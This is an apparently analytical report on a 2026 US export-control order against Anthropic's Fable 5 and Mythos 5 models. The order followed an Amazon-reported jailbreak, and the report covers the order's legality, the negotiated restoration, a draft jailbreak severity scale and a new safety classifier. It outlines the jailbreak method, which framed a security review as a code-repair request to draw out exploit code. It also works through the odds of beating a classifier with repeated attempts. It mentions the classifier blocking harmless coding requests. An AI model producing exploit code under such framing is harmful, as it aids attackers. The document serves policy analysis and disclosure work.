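The two sides had no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak was. On 30 June Anthropic proposed a scale that it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, and it published more detail soon afterwards. The draft scores a jailbreak on four criteria and adds the scores to give a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the result if the formula seems to understate the risk, but they can't lower it.

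Applied to the Amazon finding, the criteria give roughly these results:

| Criterion | What it measures | Evidence | Likely score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Eight other models could write the same exploit code | Zero, judging by the reported output |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | Several vulnerabilities but only one exploit | Low to medium |
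| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill with AI models it takes to produce a working attack | A simple request, followed by several manual steps | Medium |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Private on 11 June, in the press by 15 June | High by 15 June, debatable before then |

Capability gain matters most, because a score of zero ends the scoring and makes the finding informational. Anthropic illustrates the criterion with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used software, which became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell at that time would have been serious, since the draft assumes no other tool could have found it. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the vulnerability.

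Anthropic wrote the draft after the order, and it suits Anthropic's side of the argument. But the company had already used the idea of measuring harm against existing tools in its launch post of 9 June, where it described the danger as help that malicious actors could not have got from other sources.

A zero for capability gain still depends on what reviewers choose to measure. If they consider only what Amazon's researchers obtained, Anthropic's tests support a zero. If they consider what the technique could have obtained from harder code, nobody outside Anthropic and the government knows enough to give a score. The choice matters because a score of one would bring the other three criteria back into the calculation, and some of those scores could be high.

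The draft gives a zero for breadth only to techniques that work on a single vulnerability. Amazon's worked on several, so it would score above zero. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow, and it was in the sense that it unlocked one kind of behaviour. But the draft counts distinct targets as well as distinct tasks, and people can ask for repairs to almost any program.

One of Anthropic's own arguments raises the flaw's score for ease of weaponization. The company stressed that the technique amounted to little more than asking the model to fix some code. Such an ordinary request looks less like an attack, but it is also easier for an attacker to use. The manual work that Moussouris described lowers the score again.

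The discoverability score depends on the date. The draft gives zero to a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, which fits the situation when Amazon reported it. It gives the full score to a technique that is public or so easy to find that it is effectively public, and a reviewer could have argued for that score from the start. By 15 June, when Moussouris's account was in the press, the full score clearly applied.

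Under the draft, reviewers would also have to decide whether to raise the level, for example because a jailbreak exploits a fundamental capability and will take a long time to fix. Moussouris had given much the same point as a reason not to worry.

Because so much is left to judgement, it matters who reviews the reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who have both reported jailbreaks to AI companies, complained in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026) that developers grade the reports themselves and have a reputational reason to understate their severity. They supported Anthropic's draft as a start but wanted researchers to be able to appeal to an independent expert.

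CNAS proposed similar criteria and added one called depth, which measures whether a jailbreak works for a single answer, a longer conversation or a long task that the model carries out by itself. Amazon's finding would probably score low on depth because the researchers had to do several steps by hand, while UK AISI's would score higher. CNAS wanted CAISI and the NSA to reproduce each reported jailbreak and its variants, test them on models from across the industry, and then grade the jailbreak.

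## The dispute over whether the order was lawful

The Commerce Department could act only within the powers Congress had given it, however dangerous the flaw was. Export control law covers transfers, so the order depended on the idea that Anthropic transfers something controlled whenever it lets a foreign person use Fable 5. That idea is sound for the few people who can access the model's weights but doubtful for those who only send it questions. The government withdrew the order before any court ruled on the point.

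### Whether answering a prompt releases the model

Three days after the directive, while its text was still secret, Rozenshtein listed three things Commerce might have meant to control: the weights, the dangerous content the model can produce, or any use of the running model. He found the legal case clearest for the weights and least clear for remote use. In the letter, which Bloomberg later published, Lutnick attached the licence requirement to the models themselves, and officials evidently meant the requirement to stop people using them. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described this as expanding laws about transfers of sensitive technology to cover "mere usage".

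Under the deemed export rule, a foreign person inside the United States receives an export only if someone releases technology or source code to them. A foreign student in Boston who uses Fable 5 sends a prompt over the internet and gets an answer back, but never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. Harvard Law Review called it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release of the model's technology.

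BIS's past positions support that view. When it revised its definitions in 2016, it said that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release either, because it does not reveal the technology. By that reasoning, a foreign visitor who walks past a machine on a factory tour hasn't necessarily learned how to build one. A Fable 5 user arguably has even less access to the technology, since the visitor at least sees the machine.

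Mayer Brown pointed to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control as long as the provider did not hand over technology or source code. The opinions were still on BIS's website in June 2026. An agency can change its position, but a private letter to one company is a strange way to reverse advice that companies across the industry have relied on since 2009.

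When someone in Paris uses the model, the model itself stays on its server, so the question is whether anything controlled has left the United States. Reddie (2026) wrote in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that what crosses the border is "access to capability rather than possession of technology". But if Anthropic or one of its cloud partners ran the models in a data centre abroad, copying the weights there was an export in the ordinary sense, and Commerce could regulate it without any new legal theory.

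In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export control to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown took the bill as a sign that BIS did not yet have power over remote use. The bill is useful evidence but not proof, because only one chamber had passed it and legislators sometimes write a bill to remove doubt about a power that already exists.

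Mayer Brown questioned whether a model is "technology" at all. In ECRA, Congress defined technology as information necessary for the development, production or use of some other item. A blueprint counts because someone can build a machine from it. Lutnick did not identify any item that people need Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to develop, produce or use. The EAR's definition does contain the word "models", but the firm traced that wording back to at least 1996, long before companies sold access to systems like these.

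Alasdair Phillips-Robins, the former Commerce adviser who thought the letter might not restrict chatbot access at all, wrote in a post that Gizmodo quoted that export laws "are not a roving license to ban unsafe products". He thought an administration that feared dangerous models should work with Congress on a law to govern them.

### The case for the government

Supporters of the order could point to the broad discretion Congress had given the Commerce Department. The export lawyer Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, observed that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier AI model is the kind of dual-use capability they are meant to govern. If officials believed a jailbreak could give foreign persons new hacking abilities, the cautious course was to stop the deemed export first and settle the technical merits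 later. Reddie likewise thought ECRA looked broad enough at first glance, and noted that Commerce had signalled for about five years that it considered advanced AI within its reach.

Loveless explains why officials would want to act fast, but assumes that using a model is a deemed export. ECRA's breadth helps the government more on that point. For years Congress has not objected to BIS defining "export" to include deemed exports, so BIS could perhaps amend its regulations to include remote use as well. But it had not done so by 12 June, and Lutnick was applying the regulations as they stood.

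Another argument relies on distillation, in which someone trains a new model on an existing model's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself had often warned that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek were extracting its models' abilities this way. If a rival can reproduce much of what a model can do from enough of its answers, the government could argue that giving people access to the model amounts to giving them the technology.

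Harvard Law Review answered this by comparing distillation to the reverse engineering of ordinary software. The deemed export rule leaves out object code, even though a skilled engineer can slowly work backwards from it to something like the source code. BIS accepts that risk for ordinary programs, and Harvard Law Review saw little reason to treat the risk of distillation more strictly.

The distillation argument also does not justify an order this broad. Copying a model takes an enormous number of answers, so the argument could support limits on bulk use or on customers with links to rival laboratories, but not a licence requirement for a Canadian nurse asking one question.

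Rozenshtein's theory about outputs avoids most of these difficulties by treating the model's answer, rather than the model itself, as the controlled technology. If Fable 5 gave someone in Paris instructions for building attack software of a kind that the EAR controls, Anthropic would have sent information necessary to develop a controlled item to France. It would not matter whether the user had received the model. The theory also shows where the comparison with older cloud software fails, since an online spreadsheet mostly returns its user's own figures, while Fable 5 can tell people things they did not know.

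A control on dangerous outputs, however, would leave most uses of Fable 5 open, including essays, recipes and most programming. Rozenshtein wrote that to justify cutting off every foreign user, Commerce would have to treat the ban as a precaution, on the ground that Anthropic's safeguards could not block the dangerous answers. The legal question then depends on the disputed facts about Amazon's finding. If the technique produced only what eight other models could produce, it gave the government little reason to control every answer from Fable 5.

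Harvard Law Review separately objected that Lutnick's letter did not rest on this theory. He did not mention outputs or name any controlled item that they might help someone build. Answers the model has not yet written are also at most a potential release, which BIS had said in 2016 was not enough. Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel, whom the Cato Institute quoted in its criticism of the order, argued that the rules fit AI models badly because the government had designed them for "discrete transfers of static information between known parties". An AI model instead produces new answers on demand for people its developer may not be able to identify.

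Rozenshtein's theory is still the government's most promising one. It could support a narrower rule than the one Lutnick issued, requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving foreign users certain kinds of help with cyberattacks. Such a rule would come close to legally requiring Anthropic to run good classifiers.

### Anthropic's foreign employees

The legal case for the order was strongest as it applied to Anthropic's own engineers. An engineer who can open the files holding the weights has the complete model and, with enough computing power, could run a copy elsewhere. Rozenshtein called the weights the cleanest fit for export control. BIS had also once treated model weights as technology. The repealed AI Diffusion Rule classified them under 4E091, in which "E" is the code for technology.

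A defence lawyer might reply that the deemed export rule does not cover weights because they are more like object code, being long lists of numbers that only a computer can use. Nobody has tested that argument. BIS's earlier classification counts against it, though the rule containing that classification never took effect.

The letter did not distinguish between foreign employees who handle model weights and those who don't. A foreign employee on Anthropic's sales team who uses Fable 5 through the public app receives only answers, so the doubts about remote use apply to her as much as to any customer.

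On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. A French engineer at the company could now work with Mythos 5's weights without a licence, while the order apparently still forbade her to receive the same weights as Fable 5. Officials seem to have been thinking about products and who should get them. That is a natural way to think about safety, but export law does not define technology by product.

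Rozenshtein warned that a lasting control on weights would make it very hard for American AI companies to hire the foreign researchers they depend on.

### Military intelligence and the worldwide order

Even if using a model is an export, Lutnick needed a provision that let him require a licence for it. The first one he cited, § 744.22, deals with military intelligence in a short list of countries, but he used it to restrict people of many other nationalities, including Canadians and Kenyans.

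The government's best answer is that the regulation also covers diversion, where an item sent to one customer ends up with another. A Russian officer could use an account someone else opened in Paris, so a control limited to Russia would be easy to avoid. Mayer Brown accepted that BIS had a factual basis for finding an unacceptable risk, given what was publicly known about the models' hacking abilities. But the firm said that using this finding to require a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose, was unprecedented.

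The regulation's definitions, which PocketLaw's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* reproduces in full, create a further difficulty. A military-intelligence end use must involve items on the US Munitions List, which covers weapons and other defence articles, or in a few related export classifications. Using Fable 5 to break into a hospital's network would not normally qualify, even if a spy did it. Lutnick had better support in the separate category of military-intelligence end users, which includes the intelligence arm of a foreign army whatever it does with the model. The category excludes civilian spy agencies, some of which are covered by a different section, § 744.21.

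Under § 744.22(b), BIS may require a licence for "specific" exports. Lutnick named two models but no recipient, destination or use. The government could argue that naming the models was specific enough, but on that reading the word "specific" would barely limit BIS's power. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, a commentary from before the letter was public, compared the order with Commerce's letters to chip companies, which required licences for dealings with particular customers. No earlier letter had been as broad as this one.

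A court might well have upheld the order for Russia, China and the other listed countries, and perhaps for places known for passing goods on to them. The regulation seems much less likely to support a licence requirement for a Canadian engineer in San Francisco unless there was some reason to suspect her.

### The process behind the emerging-technology power

The second provision, § 4817(b)(1), has no list of countries, but it covers technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", according to LegalFix's copy of the statute. Subsection (a) sets out the identification process, which includes a public comment period. The official text, GovInfo's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, describes the process as "regular, ongoing" and involves the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State.

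Lutnick could rely on the phrase "interim controls", since Congress named a notice to one person as an example of such a control. An urgent power is also of little use if officials must first wait for months of public comment. But under the statute's wording, the Secretary places interim controls on technology that the agencies have already identified. On that reading, the controls cover the period between identifying a technology and publishing a final rule, and do not let the Secretary skip the identification.

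The section's history supports the slower reading. Akin Gump's *Commerce Gives Industry 30 Days to Provide Comments Regarding Possible Export Controls* explains that Congress wrote it as a substitute for a 2017 proposal to let a government committee review American companies' investments abroad, some of which might have passed critical technology to foreigners. Congress chose instead to address that risk through an interagency export control process with public notice and comment. The Bureau of Industry and Security then asked for comments before proposing any controls, including, in one notice, on how to define foundational technologies and what criteria to use to find them.

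In July, Kessler said that the letter had needed no interagency review. That is defensible under § 744.22, which lets BIS act alone, but it does not answer the objection under § 4817, which requires other agencies to take part in identifying the technology. If those agencies had already identified models like Fable 5, the government could have answered the objection by saying so.

Citing both provisions in one letter also does not obviously give Lutnick the power he used, which was to act immediately and worldwide. The first lets him act immediately only against a few countries, and the second lets him act worldwide only after a process.

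Commerce had other options, though none was both quick and clearly lawful. Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could define the technical features that worried it and publish a control under 0Y521, a holding category in the export classification system. That control would have applied to every developer with a similar model. Harvard Law Review considered financial sanctions, which the Treasury already uses to keep some cloud services from Russia, but sanctions rest on a different statute that has its own limits. The Review also considered a 2019 executive order on foreign threats to American information technology, and found that it was designed for imports.

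### Published software and free speech

Harvard Law Review saw a "plausible out" for Anthropic in § 734.7 of the EAR, which exempts widely disseminated software. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. But those people could use the model without receiving a copy of it, and Anthropic had released Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations. The exemption is also hard to reconcile with the main argument against the order, which is that users receive no part of the model when they use it. If so, Anthropic can hardly have published the model to them. Lawyers often plead inconsistent arguments in the alternative, but the exemption argument looks like the weaker of the two.

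The exemption makes more sense for developers who publish their weights online for anyone to download. Reddie noted the irony that such models have so far escaped export restrictions, because nobody can contain them after publication, while the order applied to a company that had kept its weights private.

The constitutional argument starts from the fact that a model's answers are mostly text. The First Amendment protects the free exchange of information, and Congress wrote that principle into sanctions law through the Berman Amendment, which bars the president from using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the main sanctions statute, to restrict "informational materials" such as books and films. Legion LegalTech, a customer that sued over the order, argued that this protection covers Fable 5.

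The obvious problem with that argument is that Lutnick relied on ECRA, not IEEPA. The EAR has no equivalent of the Berman Amendment, so Legion would have had to show that IEEPA applied or rely directly on the First Amendment. A direct First Amendment challenge would have had some basis, because the order restricted answers on every subject, including poetry and tax law, to address a danger in one. The government would have replied that it was regulating a powerful tool, not what anyone said with it. With national security at stake, a judge might have accepted that reply, but it would have been more convincing if the order had been narrower.

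### Four representatives ask for the reasons

The four House members who wrote to Lutnick on 18 June were well placed to ask about the order. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026, The Washington Post) describes their backgrounds. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat, represents much of Silicon Valley. Jay Obernolte, a Republican and video game developer, had published a package of AI regulations that month. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, leads his party's commission on AI, and Scott Franklin, a Republican, had served on the House's AI task force.

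Besides the evidence and the route to a licence, their twelve questions covered the legal weak points. The second asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process before treating the models as an emerging technology and, if not, what entitled it to skip the process. (They cited a paragraph of subsection (b) for this, though the comment requirement is in subsection (a).) They also asked:

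- whether other public models, including ones that anyone can download, had the same capability, and whether the department had tested them all against the same standard
- when officials first raised concerns with Anthropic, whether they asked for a voluntary pause, and whether they gave the company the facts and a chance to fix the problem
- whether Commerce had sent, or planned to send, similar letters to other developers, and whether it would make a public rule if it meant to apply the control generally.

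They wanted answers by 26 June and offered to hold a classified meeting, so secrecy alone was not a good reason for the department to stay silent. Commerce did not immediately respond to the Post's request for comment. On the day of the deadline, Lutnick relaxed the order for Mythos 5 in a letter. He found that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for certain trusted partners, but the letter did not settle the questions about his authority.

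### Kessler before the Foreign Affairs Committee

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, faced some of the same questions on 14 July, when he defended his bureau's budget before the House Foreign Affairs Committee. His prepared statement (Kessler, 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*) had "the AI Arms Race" in its title but did not mention Anthropic. It was mostly about enforcement, for which he wanted $301 million, up from $122 million.

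Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked Kessler about the reports of Andy Jassy's warning. According to S&P Global (2026), he would neither confirm nor deny them, and said the order came from "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When she pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that CAISI, elsewhere in the department, was responsible for that work. He added that the government assesses frontier models independently.

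That answer was incomplete, because Kessler did not say whether CAISI had assessed Amazon's finding before the letter went out, or what it had concluded. People familiar with the matter had told The New York Times that the department's earlier testing of Fable 5 found nothing significant. If that is right, the "evaluation" must have come from somewhere else or been done in about a day.

Ami Bera, another Democrat, praised Anthropic's cooperation but asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary path in Trump's June 2 order.

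A company that received a letter after declining the voluntary review could quote Kessler's answer in a later case to argue that the military-intelligence finding was a pretext. Section 744.22 exists to keep American products from foreign military intelligence services, not to persuade developers to join a review. Kessler may have meant only that BIS would act if a company released something dangerous without warning anyone, which would be easier to defend.

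Members of both parties disliked how BIS was working. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the bureau increasingly set major policies through private letters to single companies instead of public rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should look harder at the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", although he expected the government to write more rules on frontier models.

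### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech filed its lawsuit in federal court in Washington on 23 June. The San Jose company sells software that helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases, and it was building Fable 5 into its product. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that Legion's development team included Canadians working from Canada.

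The developers in Canada mattered to the case because they were among the people the order was meant to cover. The order did not require Anthropic to cut off American users in the United States, so the government could have argued that a purely American customer should blame Anthropic for its losses. Legion also tried to address this point in its complaint, which said that Anthropic "took no independent action" and had only obeyed a command under threat of penalties.

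Legion asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek a preliminary injunction to stop the government enforcing it in the meantime. It called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential", arguing that AI moves so fast that a company can't recover ground lost during a suspension. Legion needed to show this kind of harm to get an injunction, but the claim looks exaggerated, because Fable 5 had been available for three days and Legion could still use Opus 4.8. In a comment to Bloomberg, repeated in Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S.*, Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, raised a wider concern about what would stop the government from doing the same to OpenAI or another company.

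MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and said the order went beyond ECRA, IEEPA and the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual law for challenging federal agencies. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, the complaint also argued that no existing export classification covered access to cloud-hosted models. The published list has no such classification, but this would not have won the case alone, because § 744.22(b) applies to items that are not on the list. Legion needed the stronger argument that remote use is not an export.

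The claim under the Administrative Procedure Act faced a serious obstacle. The act lets judges strike down a decision that is arbitrary or has too little evidence behind it, and many of the complaints about Lutnick's letter were of that kind. But in 50 U.S.C. § 4821, Congress exempted actions under ECRA from most of the act, including its rules on public comment and court review. Legion could have replied that the exemption covers only actions that ECRA allows. Otherwise it would have had to show that Lutnick had violated the Constitution or exceeded his powers, and judges require a strong case that an official exceeded his powers when Congress has barred ordinary review.

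The missing evidence might therefore have mattered less in court than it did in Congress. The argument about release would have been weakened least, because it is about whether Lutnick had any power over remote use, not whether he used that power sensibly.

Judges also tend to defer to the government on national security. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) warned against assuming that they would reject the order. It noted that in March a commentator had predicted a quick defeat for the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. Three months later, the designation was still in force and the case was unresolved. The paper also suggested that Amodei's essay calling for a government power to block models might hamper Anthropic if it sued, though the essay had no bearing on whether the order was legal.

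Anthropic did not join Legion's case. When reporters asked about it, the company pointed to an earlier statement thanking the administration for its "ongoing partnership" in resolving the matter. Anthropic was negotiating with officials to get its models back, and a legal victory over those same officials could have come too late to help.

The government had not yet responded in court when Lutnick withdrew the order on 30 June. Legion dropped the suit after access returned. Diana Shutzer of Spencer Fane, one of its lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 31 July 2026).

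A judge would probably have dismissed the case anyway, because there was no longer an order to block. Courts do sometimes hear challenges to short-lived measures that the government is likely to repeat, and Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) pointed out that Lutnick had expressly kept open the option of reimposing the requirement. Legion could have tried that argument, but it had little reason to keep paying for the lawsuit once its developers had Fable 5 back.

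## How access was restored between 26 June and 1 July

Anthropic got its models back through negotiation, before the government had responded to Legion's lawsuit. The company and the government held intense daily talks after the shutdown, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief compute officer, met Lutnick and other senior officials. Dario Amodei, who had argued with officials on 12 June, mostly stayed out of the talks. This helped reduce friction, according to people familiar with the talks cited in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

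A senior official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the flaw and said that dealing with the company had created a lack of trust, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic therefore had to fix its safeguards and repair its relations with the administration. Officials told the company they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns, but they did not say publicly what that would take.

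### The letter of 26 June

On the afternoon of Friday 26 June, Lutnick wrote to Brown that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress". His department had evaluated the risk of diversion, and he had decided that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* quoted the letter's main sentence. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to transfer Mythos 5 to the organisations named in the letter's annex, to their foreign employees or to its own. All other requirements would "remain in effect until further notice", according to Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026), so Fable 5 stayed under the original order.

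The annex covered more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Anthropic called them "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers". About 200 firms had been using Mythos models through Project Glasswing earlier in June, so many of those firms were still waiting for access. Critics objected that the administration's selection of "trusted" companies was unfair and not transparent, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026).

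The directive had never covered an American hospital with no foreign staff, so such a hospital did not formally need to be on the list. But Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to listed organisations, which in practice turned an export rule about foreigners into a list of approved customers. Anthropic most likely did this because it did not want to test the limits of the order while asking officials to lift it.

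The approved organisations could still lose access to Mythos 5. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed.

Mythos 5 came back first, even though it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5. It had a limited number of known users, and officials could control the risk by deciding who they were. That also addressed the suspicion that some foreign partners had links to China. Fable 5 was open to the public, so controlling its risk depended entirely on the safeguards, which Amazon's researchers had bypassed. Wingrove and Metz took the continued restriction on Fable 5 as a sign that the government was still wary of making the technology widely available, even with Anthropic's limits on it.

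### The withdrawal of 30 June

Lutnick withdrew the directive the following Tuesday. In a post on X, he attributed the decision to BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented by" the two models, and said that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for any kind of transfer. He did not say what the evaluation had found or how the risks had changed since 12 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quoted the post and noted that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

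His letter to Brown that day gave more of an explanation. Reuters, which saw it, reported that Anthropic had agreed to:

- "proactively detect and address security risks" associated with the models
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- tell the government about any malicious activity.

The letter of 26 June had already mentioned a commitment to work on "protocols and standards and releases", but did not explain the phrase. Neither that phrase nor the list of 30 June mentions a jailbreak or a new classifier.

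Lutnick also kept the option of restoring the controls. The department could reconsider the need for a licence if circumstances changed or "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The second condition was new, as on 26 June he had reserved the right to act only if circumstances changed. The June 2 order had made cooperation with the government voluntary for every developer, but Anthropic now risked a return of the controls if it failed to provide some of that cooperation. Its promises were loose enough that the two sides could easily disagree about whether it had kept them. Anthropic's announcement did not mention this reservation.

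In the same post on X, Lutnick wrote that the department and Anthropic had spent two weeks working to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Export law lets BIS license transfers but does not give the department a general power to approve AI products. Lutnick may have been using "approve" loosely, but the word is a fair description of what had happened, since Fable 5 came back only after officials were satisfied with it.

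Isaac Harris, who runs the Frontier Security Institute, a nonprofit working on AI and national security, told Reuters that the withdrawal showed "there's now a process for standards of the US models". That was generous, because the government had not published any standard that Fable 5 had met. Officials also remained wary of the technology. On the day the controls ended, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the capabilities of the most advanced AI models to nuclear weapons (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

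### The new classifier

For the technical part of the settlement, Anthropic worked closely with the government while training an improved safety classifier for Fable 5. The classifier targets the technique described in Amazon's report, which presents a security review as a repair job. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocks this technique in over 99% of cases. It said that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. As before, blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8.

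Anthropic did not publish how many prompts it had tested or how much they differed from Amazon's originals. The 99% figure applies to "the specific technique", so it doesn't show how well the classifier would block someone who changed their approach after each refusal. Even if each attempt had only a 1% chance of getting through, independent of the others, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The true failure rate is below 1%, and Anthropic would have a chance to notice a long run of blocked requests from one account. Still, the figure is better evidence that Anthropic had blocked this technique than that it had blocked similar ones.

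Someone who repeated Amazon's requests after 1 July might have got much the same answers from the fallback model, Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own comparison, Opus 4.8 had matched everything Fable 5 did in Amazon's report. The classifier is therefore useful only if the technique could also have got Fable 5 to do something that Opus 4.8 can't. That was the government's more serious worry, and nobody had publicly tested it.

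Anthropic said that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. It wrote on X that some coding and debugging requests would go to Opus 4.8 "in the near term", and that it would refine the classifiers over the following weeks. It didn't say how many more false alarms to expect, but a programmer whose daily work resembles Amazon's request would presumably have run into them far more often than the average user.

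Moussouris had warned of a side effect like this. A classifier's input includes the code and the request but not the user's intention, so it will also block some people who only want their code repaired.

Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, where security researchers report flaws to companies, to receive reports of suspected cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It also said it was setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. Neither of these smaller changes would obviously have prevented the June crisis, since Amazon had told Anthropic about its finding promptly and the dispute was over how seriously to take it.

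### What CAISI tested

Anthropic reported that researchers at CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI does not appear to have published its own account, so it is not known what the researchers tried, how long they tested or whether they attached any qualifications. Lutnick did not cite their results in his post on X.

There is some reason to believe Anthropic's version. CAISI is part of the department that had just lifted the restrictions on Anthropic's models and could impose them again, so inventing or badly distorting CAISI's opinion would have been a foolish risk. Anthropic's version also fits the New York Times account of the department's earlier, uneventful tests. But "extraordinarily strong" could mean only that the safeguards were better than those of other models, and it does not mean that CAISI thought nobody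 could break them.

If CAISI was also impressed by the old safeguards, as Anthropic's sentence implies, the case for the original order is weaker. It would mean that the Commerce Department's own experts thought well of the protections Fable 5 had on 12 June, which their secretary had treated as inadequate. The government could reply that even strong safeguards had let something through, and that a model this capable needed better ones. Without CAISI's results, outsiders can't tell whether the second round of tests showed a real improvement or confirmed that there had been little to fix.

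### Anthropic's four commitments

Anthropic published four commitments to the government on the day of the withdrawal. It said they reflected both existing work and new proposals, but did not distinguish between them. Some of the work dated back nearly two years, to when CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements on research and testing with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. By September 2025, American and British testers had access to Anthropic's systems at various stages of development, as described in the company's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

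| Commitment | What already existed | What Anthropic added |
|---|---|---|
| Early government access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security | Voluntary testing by CAISI during development | "Expanded" access to models and safeguards before broad release, with Anthropic staff working alongside the testers |
| Rapid sharing of information on safeguards | Published reports on misuse of Claude | Notice of significant jailbreaks, new safeguards for the government to test, misuse reports before publication, and a place in the clearinghouse for software flaws that Trump ordered on 2 June |
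| Joint research | Some shared work on AI security | Dedicated teams and a "significant" amount of computing power for government testing and research |
| A common industry standard | Talks on the voluntary framework under the June 2 order | An offer to contribute tests, tools and good practice that the government could apply to every developer |

The first commitment changed the least, although it sounds the most important. Anthropic had been giving government testers early access for years and said it had done so with Fable 5. The commitment gave the government a closer look at future models, but Anthropic did not promise a minimum number of days for testing or agree to hold a model back if the testers objected.

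Most of what was new is in the second commitment, Anthropic's promise to notify the government of "significant" jailbreaks and misuse patterns. If it had been in force in early June, officials might have heard about Amazon's finding from Anthropic, with the company's assessment, instead of from Andy Jassy. But Anthropic had considered this jailbreak minor, so by its own reading of the promise it could have not reported it. The draft severity scale was supposed to settle such questions, but it was unfinished.

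The research commitment could prove expensive, though Anthropic gave no figures for staff or computing power. The fourth commitment depended on other companies, and OpenAI was not among the partners Anthropic named for the severity scale. Kahn (2026) suggested in *Anthropic's Fable model is back* that the omission might show how little the two rivals trusted each other. Anthropic did invite other developers to join.

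It is unclear how these commitments relate to the ones in Lutnick's letter. Both sets cover information about misuse and work towards common standards. But Anthropic's list is longer, and Lutnick did not say whether falling short on, for example, computing power for joint research would count as failing to keep "its commitments".

### The return on 1 July

Fable 5 came back for users around the world on Wednesday 1 July. Anthropic restored it first in its own products: the Claude.ai app, the coding tool Claude Code, the office assistant Claude Cowork, and the Claude Platform, which developers use to connect their own software. Customers of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry got access soon afterwards, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an account by the AI education company DeepLearning.AI.

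Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it had restored Mythos 5 for the American organisations approved four days earlier and was still coordinating with the government to extend access to other Glasswing partners, both domestic and foreign. The government had by then withdrawn the licence requirement for everyone, so the company no longer needed legal permission to serve any of them. It kept consulting officials anyway, perhaps because of Lutnick's threat to reimpose the controls or the earlier argument about the South Korean telecom company. An update on 1 July said that access to both models was restored, but did not say whether every Glasswing partner had Mythos 5 again.

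Subscribers on the Pro, Max and Team plans and some Enterprise plans could spend up to half of their weekly usage allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July. After that, they would have to buy usage credits to use it. Some users complained, and Anthropic extended subscription access to 12 July. The published settlement terms did not require these limits, which look like an ordinary commercial decision about an expensive model.

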